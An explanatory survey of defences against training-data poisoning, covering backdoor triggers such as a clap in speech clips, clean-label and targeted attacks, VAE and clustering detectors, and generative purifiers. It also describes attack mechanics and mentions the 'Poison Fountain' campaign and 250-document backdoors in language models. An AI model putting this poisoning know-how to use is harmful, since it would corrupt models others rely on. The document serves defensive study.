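# Detecting poisoned training data with unsupervised models and learned representations

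## Poisoned training data and what detection without labels means

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds examples to a machine-learning model's training set, or alters existing ones, so that a model trained on the data misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces the practice to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that learned signatures of computer worms. It counts BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers, as the first to plant a hidden rule that the attacker can activate at will.

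To remove poisoned examples from a training set, a defender first has to find them, usually without a confirmed poisoned example to work from. The methods covered here use models that learn the general structure of the data and turn each example into a vector of numbers, called its representation, features or embedding. Defenders hope that these vectors differ between poisoned and clean examples even when a person would see or hear nothing wrong.

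### A clap and a switched label

Google's Speech Commands dataset consists of one-second recordings of single spoken words. A classifier for it sorts clips into 12 classes: ten command words such as "left" and "stop", a class for silence and background noise, and a large class of miscellaneous words. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) poisoned the dataset by taking 5,407 clips from the miscellaneous class, about a tenth of it, adding the sound of a clap at 10% volume to the start of each clip, and relabeling them "left".

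The whole training set has 85,511 clips, so the poisoning rate, meaning the poisoned share of the training set, was 6.3%. Many papers instead give the poisoned share of one class, and the two figures can differ widely. In *Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders*, Mehlman, Shi and colleagues ran nearly the same attack and also poisoned "10%" of the miscellaneous class, but they had capped every class at around 3,000 clips, so their poisoning rate was just under 1%.

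A classifier learns whatever in its input predicts the label. In this training set, a clap at the start of a clip goes with the label "left", so the model learns to identify "left" by the sound of the word and also to label a clip "left" when it starts with a clap. This second rule is a backdoor, and the clap is its trigger. The miscellaneous class is the source class, and "left" is the target class. When Thebaud and colleagues gave the trained model new miscellaneous words with a clap added, it labeled 99.75% of them "left" (the attack success rate).

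Ordinary testing would not reveal this attack, because a developer's clean test set contains no claps and the model performs normally on it. Accuracy in the experiment did fall, from 94.56% to 86.91%, but the test set had claps on every clip of the source class. Those clips made up about a twelfth of the total, which is enough to account for roughly the whole drop. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore argues for reporting attack success rate as well as accuracy on clean data.

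Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, put the threat model in general terms. The attacker gets a clean training set S and a budget α, the largest fraction of S open to tampering (1%, say). They split S into a part A to poison, with |A| ≤ α|S|, and a part C to leave alone. A trigger function τ adds the pattern to an example and sets its label, and the poisoned part P = τ(A) goes back into the training set in place of A. Write Perf(X → Y) for the average performance, on test set Y, of a model trained on X. For a set T of test inputs the attacker wants two things:

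- Effectiveness: Perf(C ∪ P → τ(T)) is large, so that inputs with the trigger get the attacker's label.
- Imperceptibility: Perf(C ∪ P → T) ≈ Perf(S → T), so that inputs without the trigger come out as they would have anyway.

The defender sees only the mixed dataset C ∪ P. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the defender also does not know how many examples the attacker changed, which attack they used, or which label they are targeting.

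### Backdoors, targeted poisoning and unlearnable data

The clap attack is dirty-label poisoning: every poisoned clip carries a wrong label, which a listener who checked the clip would notice. In clean-label poisoning, the label stays correct. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on backdoor defence, describes a clean-label backdoor in which the attacker takes examples that already belong to the target class and adds only the trigger. In the clap example, the attacker would add claps to genuine recordings of "left". The model can still learn the rule, though less readily, and NIST notes that such attacks typically need more poisoned examples. Because the labels are correct, checking them does not reveal the attack. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) concludes that defences against clean-label attacks have to look for anomalies in the representation or in the course of training.

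Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. In a feature collision attack, an attacker who wants a model to label one particular photograph of a cat as "dog" takes correctly labelled photographs of dogs and adjusts their pixels very slightly, until their representations are close to that of the cat photograph. A model trained on them learns to label that region of feature space "dog", and so mislabels the cat. Han and colleagues point out that a backdoor affects a whole region of possible inputs, while this attack affects a single point, so overall accuracy barely changes. The altered pictures are also hard for people to spot. Han and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected the products of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned examples that had subtle changes and correct labels.

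Availability attacks aim to make a model perform badly overall. An early one, from 2008, added spam filled with words from legitimate messages to a spam filter's training data, which caused the filter to block legitimate mail. NIST considers such attacks usually easy to notice because standard performance measures drop sharply. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a related case, unlearnable examples, in which an entire training set is subtly changed but every label stays correct. The changes are often no more than 8 steps per pixel value on a scale of 0 to 255. A model trained on the altered images often does little better than guessing on clean ones, because the added noise predicts the label more easily than the real content does, so the model learns the noise. The person adding the noise may well be the owner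 of the images, who wants to stop others from training on them. Filtering is of little use because every example is altered, leaving no clean majority to keep, and Yu and colleagues instead study purifying the images.

These attacks differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters at test time to fool a trained model. The model's training set may be clean, in which case there is no poisoned example to find. A backdoor attack requires the trigger to be in both the training data and the test input, and NIST describes it as the only attack in the literature with that requirement. Targeted poisoning and unlearnable examples don't require any change to the test input.

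Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, attempts an availability attack on the scale of the web. It supplies links that website owners can hide in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers collect code full of logic errors and other bugs, according to Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026), which relays reporting by The Register. The attack has no trigger and no chosen output. The project's website states the aim as "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Whether it inflicts any is unknown, and Landymore leaves open how many sites will join and how easily companies can filter out the material. The project has had at least some uptake. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a third-party plugin for forum software, serves the poisoned pages but by default lists them in robots.txt, the file that asks crawlers to stay away,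 so crawlers that respect the file don't collect them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes a growing online movement with the same goal. People's Daily's *治理“AI污染”要防管结合* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator has made "AI data poisoning" a priority target of an enforcement campaign.

### Three senses of "without labels"

The word "label" has two meanings here. A clip in the speech dataset has a class label, such as "left". It could also have a label marking it as poisoned or clean, if anyone had checked. Researchers who call a detector unsupervised may mean that it uses neither kind of label, or only that it doesn't use class labels at one stage of the work.

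*No poison labels* means that nobody has marked any example as poisoned or clean. The detector can still use the class labels. A defender can train an ordinary classifier on the suspect data, including any wrong labels, and then search the classifier's internal representation for odd groups of examples. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, two widely cited detectors from 2018, work this way.

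*Label-free features* come from a model that learned from the inputs alone, although the defender consults the class labels afterwards. In the clap example, training on the poisoned labels pushes a classifier to represent clapped clips like real recordings of "left", because it has to give both the same answer. A model trained without labels cannot connect the clap with "left". If it groups clips by the spoken word, a clapped clip stays among other miscellaneous words, where its label "left" looks out of place. This check can fail if the model groups clips by the clap instead, because the poisoned clips then sit together and agree on their label. It also can't detect clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoned examples have correct labels.

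*No class labels* means that the dataset never had any. LAION and COYO, two large collections from the web, consist of images paired with the text found next to them. They have no fixed list of classes, so a defender cannot inspect one class at a time. A defender can check whether an image and its caption fit together, or whether a pair is unusual in some other way, but the caption comes from the same untrusted source as the image. Such collections are also cheap to poison because they store web addresses. Han and colleagues recount how an attacker could have bought expired domains from the index and so controlled 0.01% of the pairs, which is 40,000 pairs in a set of 400 million. The slides of UC San Diego's *Lecture9 data poisoning* put the price at $60. The text that language models train on mostly lacks class labels as well, and *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand,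 2026) reports that as few as 250 documents can open a backdoor there.

A detector that needs no labels marking which examples are poisoned can still depend on class labels. Thebaud and colleagues built one that uses label-free features, but it could not run on LAION because its last step is a vote over class labels.

### From suspicion scores to a cleaned training set

Most detectors follow the same steps. The defender learns a representation of the data, uses it to score how suspicious each example looks, and flags every example above a chosen threshold. The defender then removes the flagged examples or corrects their labels, and trains the real model on the resulting data. NIST classifies this as training data sanitization. The threshold is hard to choose because the natural choice would be to flag as many examples as the attacker poisoned, and the defender does not know that number.

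Take an invented training set of 10,000 clips, 100 of them poisoned, and one detector at two thresholds:

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned clips flagged (of 100) | 95 | 60 |
| Clean clips flagged (of 9,900) | 495 | 40 |
| True positive rate | 95% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 16% | 60% |
| Poisoned clips left in the set | 5 | 40 |

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. It depends on the poisoning rate as well as on the detector. At the loose threshold, five out of six discarded clips were clean because clean clips outnumber poisoned ones 99 to 1.

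AUC summarizes the scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose two poisoned clips score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean clips score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of one poisoned and one clean clip, and the poisoned clip scores higher in five, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

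The strict threshold has better precision but might still be the worse choice, because it misses 40 poisoned clips, and Thebaud and colleagues found that a few dozen were enough to sharply raise the attack success rate. Removing a fair share of the poison may achieve nothing. When they discarded a random 30% of the training data, the attack still succeeded 99.51% of the time. With every poisoned clip removed, it succeeded 0.25% of the time, which is presumably the model's normal rate of mistaking other words for "left". A defence should therefore be judged ultimately by the attack success rate after retraining, but not by that alone, since throwing out most of the dataset would also stop the attack while ruining accuracy and wasting examples. Han and colleagues require a defence to stop the attack, keep accuracy close to what clean data would have given, and waste few examples.

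Researchers disagree about what the score should measure. Some train a generative model, which learns to compress and reproduce examples, and look for groups that it encodes differently, as Mehlman and colleagues did with a variational autoencoder. Others measure density, expecting poisoned examples to form their own cluster or lie in a sparse part of feature space. Thebaud and colleagues cluster clips by features computed without labels, then discard any clip whose label differs from the majority in its cluster. Han and colleagues add trusted data, a small set of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. All these methods assume some form of latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in some representation. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no general detector exists, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish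 a trigger from the features that belong in the dataset.

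## Variational autoencoders and other generative models

A generative model learns to produce data resembling its training examples. It can train on the inputs alone, so it never learns to associate a trigger such as a clap with the label "left". Mehlman and colleagues build on this in their 2023 detector for poisoned speech data. A class that an attacker has targeted contains both genuine examples and mislabeled examples from another class. The poisoned labels push a classifier to represent the two groups alike. A generative model trained without labels has no such pressure, so the two groups should remain distinguishable in its representation.

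This only works if the model keeps whatever distinguishes the poisoned examples, which could be the different word, the trigger or both. Mehlman and colleagues chose a variational autoencoder (VAE). How much of its input a VAE keeps depends on its training objective.

### The VAE objective

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an input x into a short latent vector z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. In a VAE the encoder outputs a distribution over latent vectors, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension, and training draws z at random from it. Kong and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders*, write the loss for one example as

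ℓ(x) = β · KL( Q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I) ) − E[ log P(x|z) ]

The last term is the reconstruction error, which usually reduces to the squared difference between x and the decoder's output. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution Q is from a fixed prior, the standard normal N(0, I). The number β sets the balance between the two terms, and the original VAE has β = 1.

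The divergence penalizes the encoder for passing information through z. For one latent dimension it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, the divergence is zero, but z is pure noise and the decoder can't use it. If it outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some input, z carries precise information about that input and the divergence is about 3.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Training therefore keeps a detail only if it reduces reconstruction error by more than it increases the divergence. A loud clap on several hundred clips probably meets this condition, but a change of a few brightness steps per pixel may not. Discarding such changes makes them harder to detect, but it also removes them from the reconstruction.

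### Splitting each class in two

Mehlman and colleagues trained their VAE on the poisoned speech dataset itself, using spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time. Their model has a latent vector for each time step and another for the whole clip. The whole-clip vector, 64 numbers long, turned out to be the most useful. The detector then works as follows:

1. Encode every clip and group the latent vectors by class label.
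2. Within each class, whiten the vectors (rescale them so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated) and reduce them to 24 numbers with principal component analysis, PCA.
3. Split the class in two with k-means, which places two centers and assigns each vector to the nearer one.
4. Fit a Gaussian distribution to each half.
5. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of each half's vectors under the other half's Gaussian. The mean of the two results is the class's poison score.

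K-means will split any class into two clusters, so the split itself is not evidence of poisoning. The score measures how badly each cluster predicts the other. In the simplest case, where both clusters are one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means a distance d apart, the score is ½ ln(2π) + (1 + d²)/2, which is 3.4 for d = 2 and 9.4 for d = 4. The score also depends on the dataset and the VAE, so the defender looks for a class whose score stands out. K-means results vary with the random starting point, so Mehlman and colleagues average the score over ten runs.

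Once a class stands out, the same split is used to sort its clips. A vote over the ten runs assigns each clip to one half, and a person listens to a few clips to check which half is poisoned. The method needs class labels but no poison labels.

In the main experiment, which poisoned 10% of the miscellaneous class (just under 1% of the training set), the target class scored almost twice as high as the clean classes. The split of that class into clean and poisoned clips had an adjusted Rand score of 0.978, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true split and about 0 is what random grouping would give. The split was right for 99.5% of clips, but a detector that flagged nothing would have been right for about 91%, because only about one clip in eleven was poisoned. After the team removed the flagged clips and retrained, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%, and accuracy on clean clips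 rose from 89% to 91%. Activation clustering and spectral signatures, run on the same data, either missed many poisoned clips or flagged many clean ones.

The VAE was necessary. When Mehlman and colleagues applied PCA directly to the waveforms, or to two standard kinds of acoustic features, the clusters were unrelated to the poison and the Rand score was about 0.

They then tested the same trained VAE on 220 other attacks, using every pairing of 11 speech classes as source and target, once with the clap and once with a whistle absent from the VAE's training data. They also ran 100 trials on clean data. The AUC for telling poisoned classes from clean ones is given as 0.9617 in a caption and 0.967 in the text. Separating poisoned clips from clean ones within a class was harder. The Rand score reached 0.95 in about 72% of the clap attacks and 62% of the whistle attacks. A defender could still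 train one VAE and use it to check copies of a popular dataset from several suppliers. The team left open whether one VAE could work for different datasets.

In most of the cases where the detector missed the target class, the trigger was a clap and the target was the miscellaneous class. That class contains many different words even when it is clean, so the impostors had no single distribution to differ from. When the attacker used a whistle instead, the detector found the miscellaneous class but still separated the clips poorly. If the VAE had encoded the clap strongly, the clapped clips would probably have stood out among the miscellaneous words too. Much of the separation in other classes may therefore have come from the impostors being the wrong word. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned clips would contain the right word, and the experiments left out every case in which source and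 target were the same class.

Mehlman and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the source class from 1% to 30%. The detector also failed to find the target class at 1%, which is about 30 clips, or roughly 0.1% of the training set. K-means with two centers tends to split a group near the middle, so it is poorly suited to separating one clip in a hundred. That little poison might be enough for an attacker. Thebaud and colleagues, who later clustered similar speech data using self-supervised DINO features, found that a few dozen clips were enough to raise attack success sharply.

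### Scores based on error

An autoencoder can also be used to flag unusual examples by their high reconstruction error. A model trained mostly on normal data should reconstruct normal data well and unusual data poorly. This method can miss poisoned examples that are ordinary images with flipped labels, because flipping the label doesn't change the image, so its reconstruction error is still low.

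Razmi and Xiong (2021), in *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, fill the hole by attaching a small classifier to the latent vector and training it together with the decoder. Their score is

Error(x) = α · (reconstruction error) + (1 − α) · (classification loss)

An altered image raises the first part and a wrong label raises the second. In the experiments, α = 0.66 worked reasonably well for every attack tested.

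If the detector trains on poisoned data for long enough, though, the classifier also fits the wrong labels, and the poisoned examples no longer stand out by their high classification loss. Stopping early avoids this but leaves the decoder undertrained. The improved version, CAE+, takes the classification loss from a network whose training is stopped early and the reconstruction error from a second autoencoder that trains for longer. To avoid guessing how many examples are poisoned, Razmi and Xiong fit a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores and discard the group with the higher errors. With ten poisoned points for every 100 clean ones, this did almost as well as a threshold based on the true number of poisoned points.

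The experiments used small two-class problems, such as telling handwritten 4s from 0s, and attacked a support vector machine, an older type of classifier that draws one boundary between two classes. The attacks were meant to lower its overall accuracy, and the strongest cut it to about 60% with 10% poison. Filtering with CAE+ restored accuracy on the digits to nearly the original 99%. On photographs of airplanes and cars, the defence remained effective with as much as 30% poison. CAE+ missed many poisoned points from one attack, which altered images and kept their labels, but most of the missed points had barely been changed and did little damage.

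Razmi and Xiong did not test backdoors, and their result may not carry over to them, because CAE+ depends on poisoned examples being harder to learn than clean ones early in training. Flipped labels scattered over ordinary images are hard to learn because no pattern predicts them. A trigger that always comes with the same label may be easier to learn than the real content, in which case the classification loss on poisoned examples would be low from the start. Another problem is that the Gaussian mixture returns two groups even when the data is clean.

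Kong and Chaudhuri look for examples that the model fits well only because it trained on them. The influence of a training example xᵢ on an input z is the loss on z when the model trains without xᵢ, minus the loss on z when it trains with xᵢ. Self-influence is the case z = xᵢ. Retraining a VAE once for every example would take far too long, so they estimate influence from gradients at several points during training. For self-influence, the estimate is the sum of the squared lengths of the example's gradients at those points. Images with high self-influence tended to have high loss and were hard to recognize or unusually high in contrast.

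As a test of data cleaning, they mixed 1,000 images from the EMNIST character dataset into the MNIST set of handwritten digits, and 1,000 celebrity faces into CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of animals and vehicles. They sorted each mixture by self-influence and measured how early the foreign images turned up. On a scale where 0.5 is random order, the results were 0.887 for the digits and 0.760 for the photographs. The result for the photographs was probably weaker because the VAE fitted CIFAR-10 poorly. In a basic check of whether a training image has more influence on itself than any other image does, about 99% of the digits passed but only about 61% of the photographs.

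No image in these tests was poisoned, and backdoor poison differs from stray faces because it comes in bulk. If 300 clips share the same clap, the model can still learn the clap from the other 299 after one is removed, so each clip has little influence on itself. Kong and Chaudhuri's analysis of a simpler density estimator, based on the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor, shows something similar. Self-influence in that estimator is highest for points in an isolated cluster of exactly k members and lower for points in larger clusters. Self-influence looks better suited to finding a single odd example than a large group of similar poisoned ones.

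### Why likelihood on raw pixels misleads

None of these detectors uses the most obvious score from a generative model, the probability it assigns to the example itself. It is an old idea to train a model of the data's density p(x) and flag examples with low p(x). Researchers have tested it thoroughly for out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike the training data, and it fails in a strange way on images.

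In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns images into simple noise and gives an exact density for each image. Likelihood is usually reported in bits per dimension, the average number of bits the model would need to encode one pixel value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers only 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave the average house number a density around 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the average new photograph from the dataset it was trained on.

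The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so a few unusual images did not cause this. The same thing happened with a VAE and with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. The effect occurs in only one direction, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher scores to CIFAR-10.

Simplicity explains most of why generative models can assign high likelihoods to images unlike their training data. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) took images of random noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks until each was a single flat color. The likelihood rose at every step, although none of the images resembled the training data. Across a dozen datasets, an image's size after lossless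 compression predicted its likelihood so closely that Serrà and colleagues remark that a file compressor could nearly replace the generative model. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was stronger than −0.9, with smaller compressed sizes corresponding to higher likelihoods.

A model can give high density to images that it would almost never produce, as an example with a biased coin shows. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are roughly 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads, so that total comes up about 8% of the time, while 100 heads essentially never does. Sequences with around 60 heads are typical, even though each one is less probable than 100 heads.

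In high dimensions, a model may almost never generate the points to which it assigns the highest density. In a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d from it. With 3,072 dimensions, that distance is about 55. If the center is a plain gray image, that image has the highest density, but the model almost never generates it.

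*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a test that compares the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of inputs with the average over the training data. The test flags the batch if the difference is large in either direction, including when the batch's likelihood is suspiciously high. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of house-number batches with two images each and all of those with ten.

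A defender doesn't have such batches, because grouping the poisoned examples together would require knowing which they are. The test is also weak when the outliers are similar to the normal data. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a related set of photographs, even with 150 images in each batch. When the training data were celebrity faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images overlapped so closely with those of the faces that no test of this kind could separate them.

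Serrà and colleagues correct the likelihood for an image's simplicity. Their score is S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x), where L(x) is the image's size after general-purpose compression and both terms are in bits per dimension. An image scores high when the compressor encodes it in fewer bits than the trained model does. With Glow, this raised the AUC for detecting house numbers from 0.083, far worse than guessing, to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, the AUC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow and from 0.526 to 0.535 with a version of PixelCNN. The CIFAR-100 figures are probably the better guide to poisoning, since a poisoned image is usually an ordinary image with a small change. If the trigger is a plain patch, it might even make the image simpler and so raise its likelihood.

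*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a third reply, which is to train several generative models and penalize inputs for which their likelihoods differ. This multiplies the compute needed for training, and in their 2019 paper Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the method's reported results.

Better generative models have not solved the problem. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) reports significant gains from applying the typicality test to single images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step. But its test cases were house numbers, flat colors and random noise, all very different from photographs. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) finds the same bias toward simple images in rectified flows, a newer type of model related to diffusion models. *Out-of-Distribution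 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that typicality has the same faults as density. If a model divides dogs into 100 breeds and treats cats as one kind, any dog looks about 100 times as unusual as any cat, simply because the model has more categories for dogs. The paper also finds that detection eventually gets worse as a model's likelihood on normal data improves.

Likelihood has worked better on learned features than on pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still assigns higher likelihood to images of house numbers. They then trained a diffusion model on features from a pre-trained image encoder, and likelihood became a useful score. With ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, as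 the normal data and four other datasets as outliers, the average AUC was 0.64 using features from the self-supervised encoder MAE, 0.87 with DINO and 0.93 with DINOv2. A much simpler score, the distance to the nearest neighbors in the same feature space, did about as well with all three (0.67, 0.87 and 0.93). Performance seems to depend mostly on the encoder, which is also a reason to expect good results from detectors that fit normalizing flows to self-supervised features. Mehlman and colleagues' method also computes its likelihoods on latent vectors, one class at a time.

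### Purifying the data instead

Diffusion models and energy-based models appear in work on poisoning mainly as purifiers. A purifier passes every training image through a generative model, and the classifier then trains on the output. The defender doesn't have to flag images, set a threshold or discard data, but every clean image loses some quality and the defender may never find out whether there was an attack. Purification also doesn't correct labels. Removing the clap from the poisoned clips in Thebaud and colleagues' dataset would probably remove the backdoor, but thousands of clips would still have the wrong label. Purification is therefore most useful against clean-label attacks, which alter only the pixels.

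The unlearnable examples that Yu and colleagues study are a case of this kind, and their method shows how the price on information in a VAE can remove poison. They train a VAE on the altered images with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · max( KL, target )

where x̂ is the reconstruction and the target sets how much information the latent vector may carry. With a small target the reconstructions are blurry, and the added noise is among the first things to go. At equal image quality, classifiers trained on the VAE's output were more accurate than classifiers trained on JPEG-compressed images.

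Yu and colleagues give a theoretical reason. If a feature's mean differs by 2δ between two classes and its standard deviation within each class is σ, then after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1, its divergence from a standard normal lies between ½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ ln(1 + r²), where r = δ/σ. The divergence is at most 0.35 nats for r = 1 and at least 1.6 nats for r = 10. A feature that separates the classes very cleanly therefore has a high divergence, and a VAE with a tight limit on divergence distorts it most. The noise in strong unlearnable examples has this property because it differs between classes and varies little within one.

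The full method, D-VAE, adds a second decoder that is trained to predict what the reconstruction left out, using the latent vector and one learned vector per class. Because the noise is similar within a class, this decoder can predict much of it, and the defender subtracts the prediction from the image. In a second round with a looser budget, the defender subtracts what remains and then uses the reconstruction as the clean image. Across eight kinds of unlearnable CIFAR-10, average test accuracy rose from 15.7% to 90.0%, compared with 94.6% for training on the original images. Adversarial training, a common but compute-intensive defence, reached 74.7%. A diffusion purifier called AVATAR reached 84.7%, even though its model had trained on clean CIFAR-10.

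D-VAE can also serve as a detector when only part of the dataset is unlearnable. The defender adds the predicted noise to every image, trains a classifier on the result and flags the original images that the classifier labels correctly. This caught practically all the altered images, but with many false alarms. When a fifth of the dataset carried one kind of noise, precision was 0.47, so in a set of 50,000 images it would flag about 11,000 clean images along with the 10,000 altered ones. Discarding all the flagged images would be wasteful, but Yu and colleagues purify and keep them, so a false alarm only slightly reduces image quality. Classifiers trained on the resulting data were 93.2% accurate.

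A diffusion purifier typically adds random noise to an image until the noise masks the attacker's changes, then runs the model's denoising steps to recover a clean-looking image. An energy-based model assigns each image x an energy E(x), which is low for images like its training data, and models the density as proportional to e^(−E(x)). To purify an image, the defender takes many small steps toward lower energy, with a little randomness in each: x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) · noise, where η is the step size. PureGen, a 2024 method, has a diffusion version and an energy-based version, and both need hundreds of steps per image.

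Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PUREVQ-GAN*, replace those steps with a single pass through an autoencoder. Its encoder divides a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid and replaces the vector at each position with the nearest of 512 learned codes. An attacker's tiny adjustments rarely survive the rounding. A second network, trained to tell real images from reconstructions, keeps the output sharp. The purifier trains on the same poisoned data as the classifier. Branch and colleagues tested it at a 1% poisoning rate against Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor, and Gradient Matching, which targets particular images and needs no trigger:

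| Defence | Gradient Matching: attack success | Accuracy | Narcissus: attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.8% | 44% | 94.9% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 90.0% | 1.8% | 92.9% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 90.9% | 1.6% | 91.0% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% | 93.0% | 1.4% | 92.9% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.8% | 1.6% | 94.6% |

In the table, ordinary JPEG compression stopped these attacks about as well as any of the generative models did, so the models add only one to three points of accuracy, and in some cases less. PureVQ-GAN also runs more than 50 times as fast as the methods that take hundreds of steps. Branch and colleagues report a reconstruction quality above 40 decibels, which would make the copy almost identical to the original. That figure is hard to believe, because 64 positions with 512 possible codes each amount to 576 bits, or 72 bytes, which is very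 little for an almost perfect copy of even a small color photograph.

All the attacks in that comparison make small changes to many pixels. The results may not apply to visible patches, because a purifier that preserves an image's content may preserve the patch too.

Purifiers also differ in how much clean data they need. AVATAR needs a lot, which limits its use because a defender with that much clean data could train on it instead. *ECLIPSE* (2024) starts with very few clean images and enlarges that set to train its diffusion model. D-VAE and PureVQ-GAN need no clean data. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also works without it, for models that take in images and produce text by filling in masked words.

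DataElixir uses diffusion models to remove triggers and restore the original features, but it only partly stopped a newer backdoor attack tested in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026). Purification lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 78% on a dataset based on CIFAR-10, from 72% to 51% on one based on ImageNet, and from 98% to 82% on one made from celebrity faces.

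## Clusters and density in feature space

In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the distance from an image to its nearest neighbors in feature space worked about as well as the likelihood from a diffusion model trained on the same features. A defender may therefore be able to skip the generative model and use only the distances between points. Computing the features takes little extra work, because the defender has to train a network anyway.

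But that network is usually a classifier trained on the poisoned data, and the poisoned labels push it to represent a clapped clip like a genuine "left". Two papers argue that training also separates poisoned examples from genuine ones. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) explain that the classifier recognizes a genuine example by the features of the target class, but gives a poisoned one the same label because of the features of the source class together with the trigger, so the activations inside the network should differ. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) add that training amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so well. Both papers found that the defender needs learned features. Chen and colleagues correctly sorted 58.6% of handwritten digits into poisoned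 and clean by clustering the raw images, and 99.97% by clustering the classifier's activations. Tran and colleagues could not find the poison in raw photographs.

Some researchers expect poisoned examples to cluster in feature space because hundreds of images share a trigger, so they look for a second cluster inside a class. Others expect poisoned examples to be isolated points, so they look for examples with unusually distant neighbors. A small, tight cluster is highly suspicious by the first approach but may look normal by the second.

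### Splitting a class into clusters

Activation clustering, the detector that Chen and colleagues built, relies on the crowd picture. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data, records the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example, and sorts the examples by class. Within each class, independent component analysis reduces the activations to ten numbers and k-means splits them in two. Since k-means splits clean classes too, Chen and colleagues tried several tests for telling which classes are poisoned:

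- Relative size. With 15% of a class poisoned, the clusters usually held 15% and 85% of the examples, while clean classes tended to split nearly in half. The two cases can overlap, however. One clean class of digits split 30 to 70, and one poisoned class of traffic signs split 29 to 71.
- Silhouette score. For each point this is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its mean distance to its own cluster and b its mean distance to the other. Most poisoned classes averaged at least 0.15 and all clean ones at most 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
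- Reclassification. The defender retrains the model without one cluster, then has the new model classify that cluster. The score is the number of examples that get their given label, divided by the number that get the most common other label. It was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

Reclassification was the most reliable test but requires another training run. It also reveals the source class, since the new model gives most poisoned examples their true label. The defender can then correct the labels and continue training. In a digit classifier, this removed the backdoor after 14 passes over the corrected examples, compared with 80 passes over the full dataset when training from scratch.

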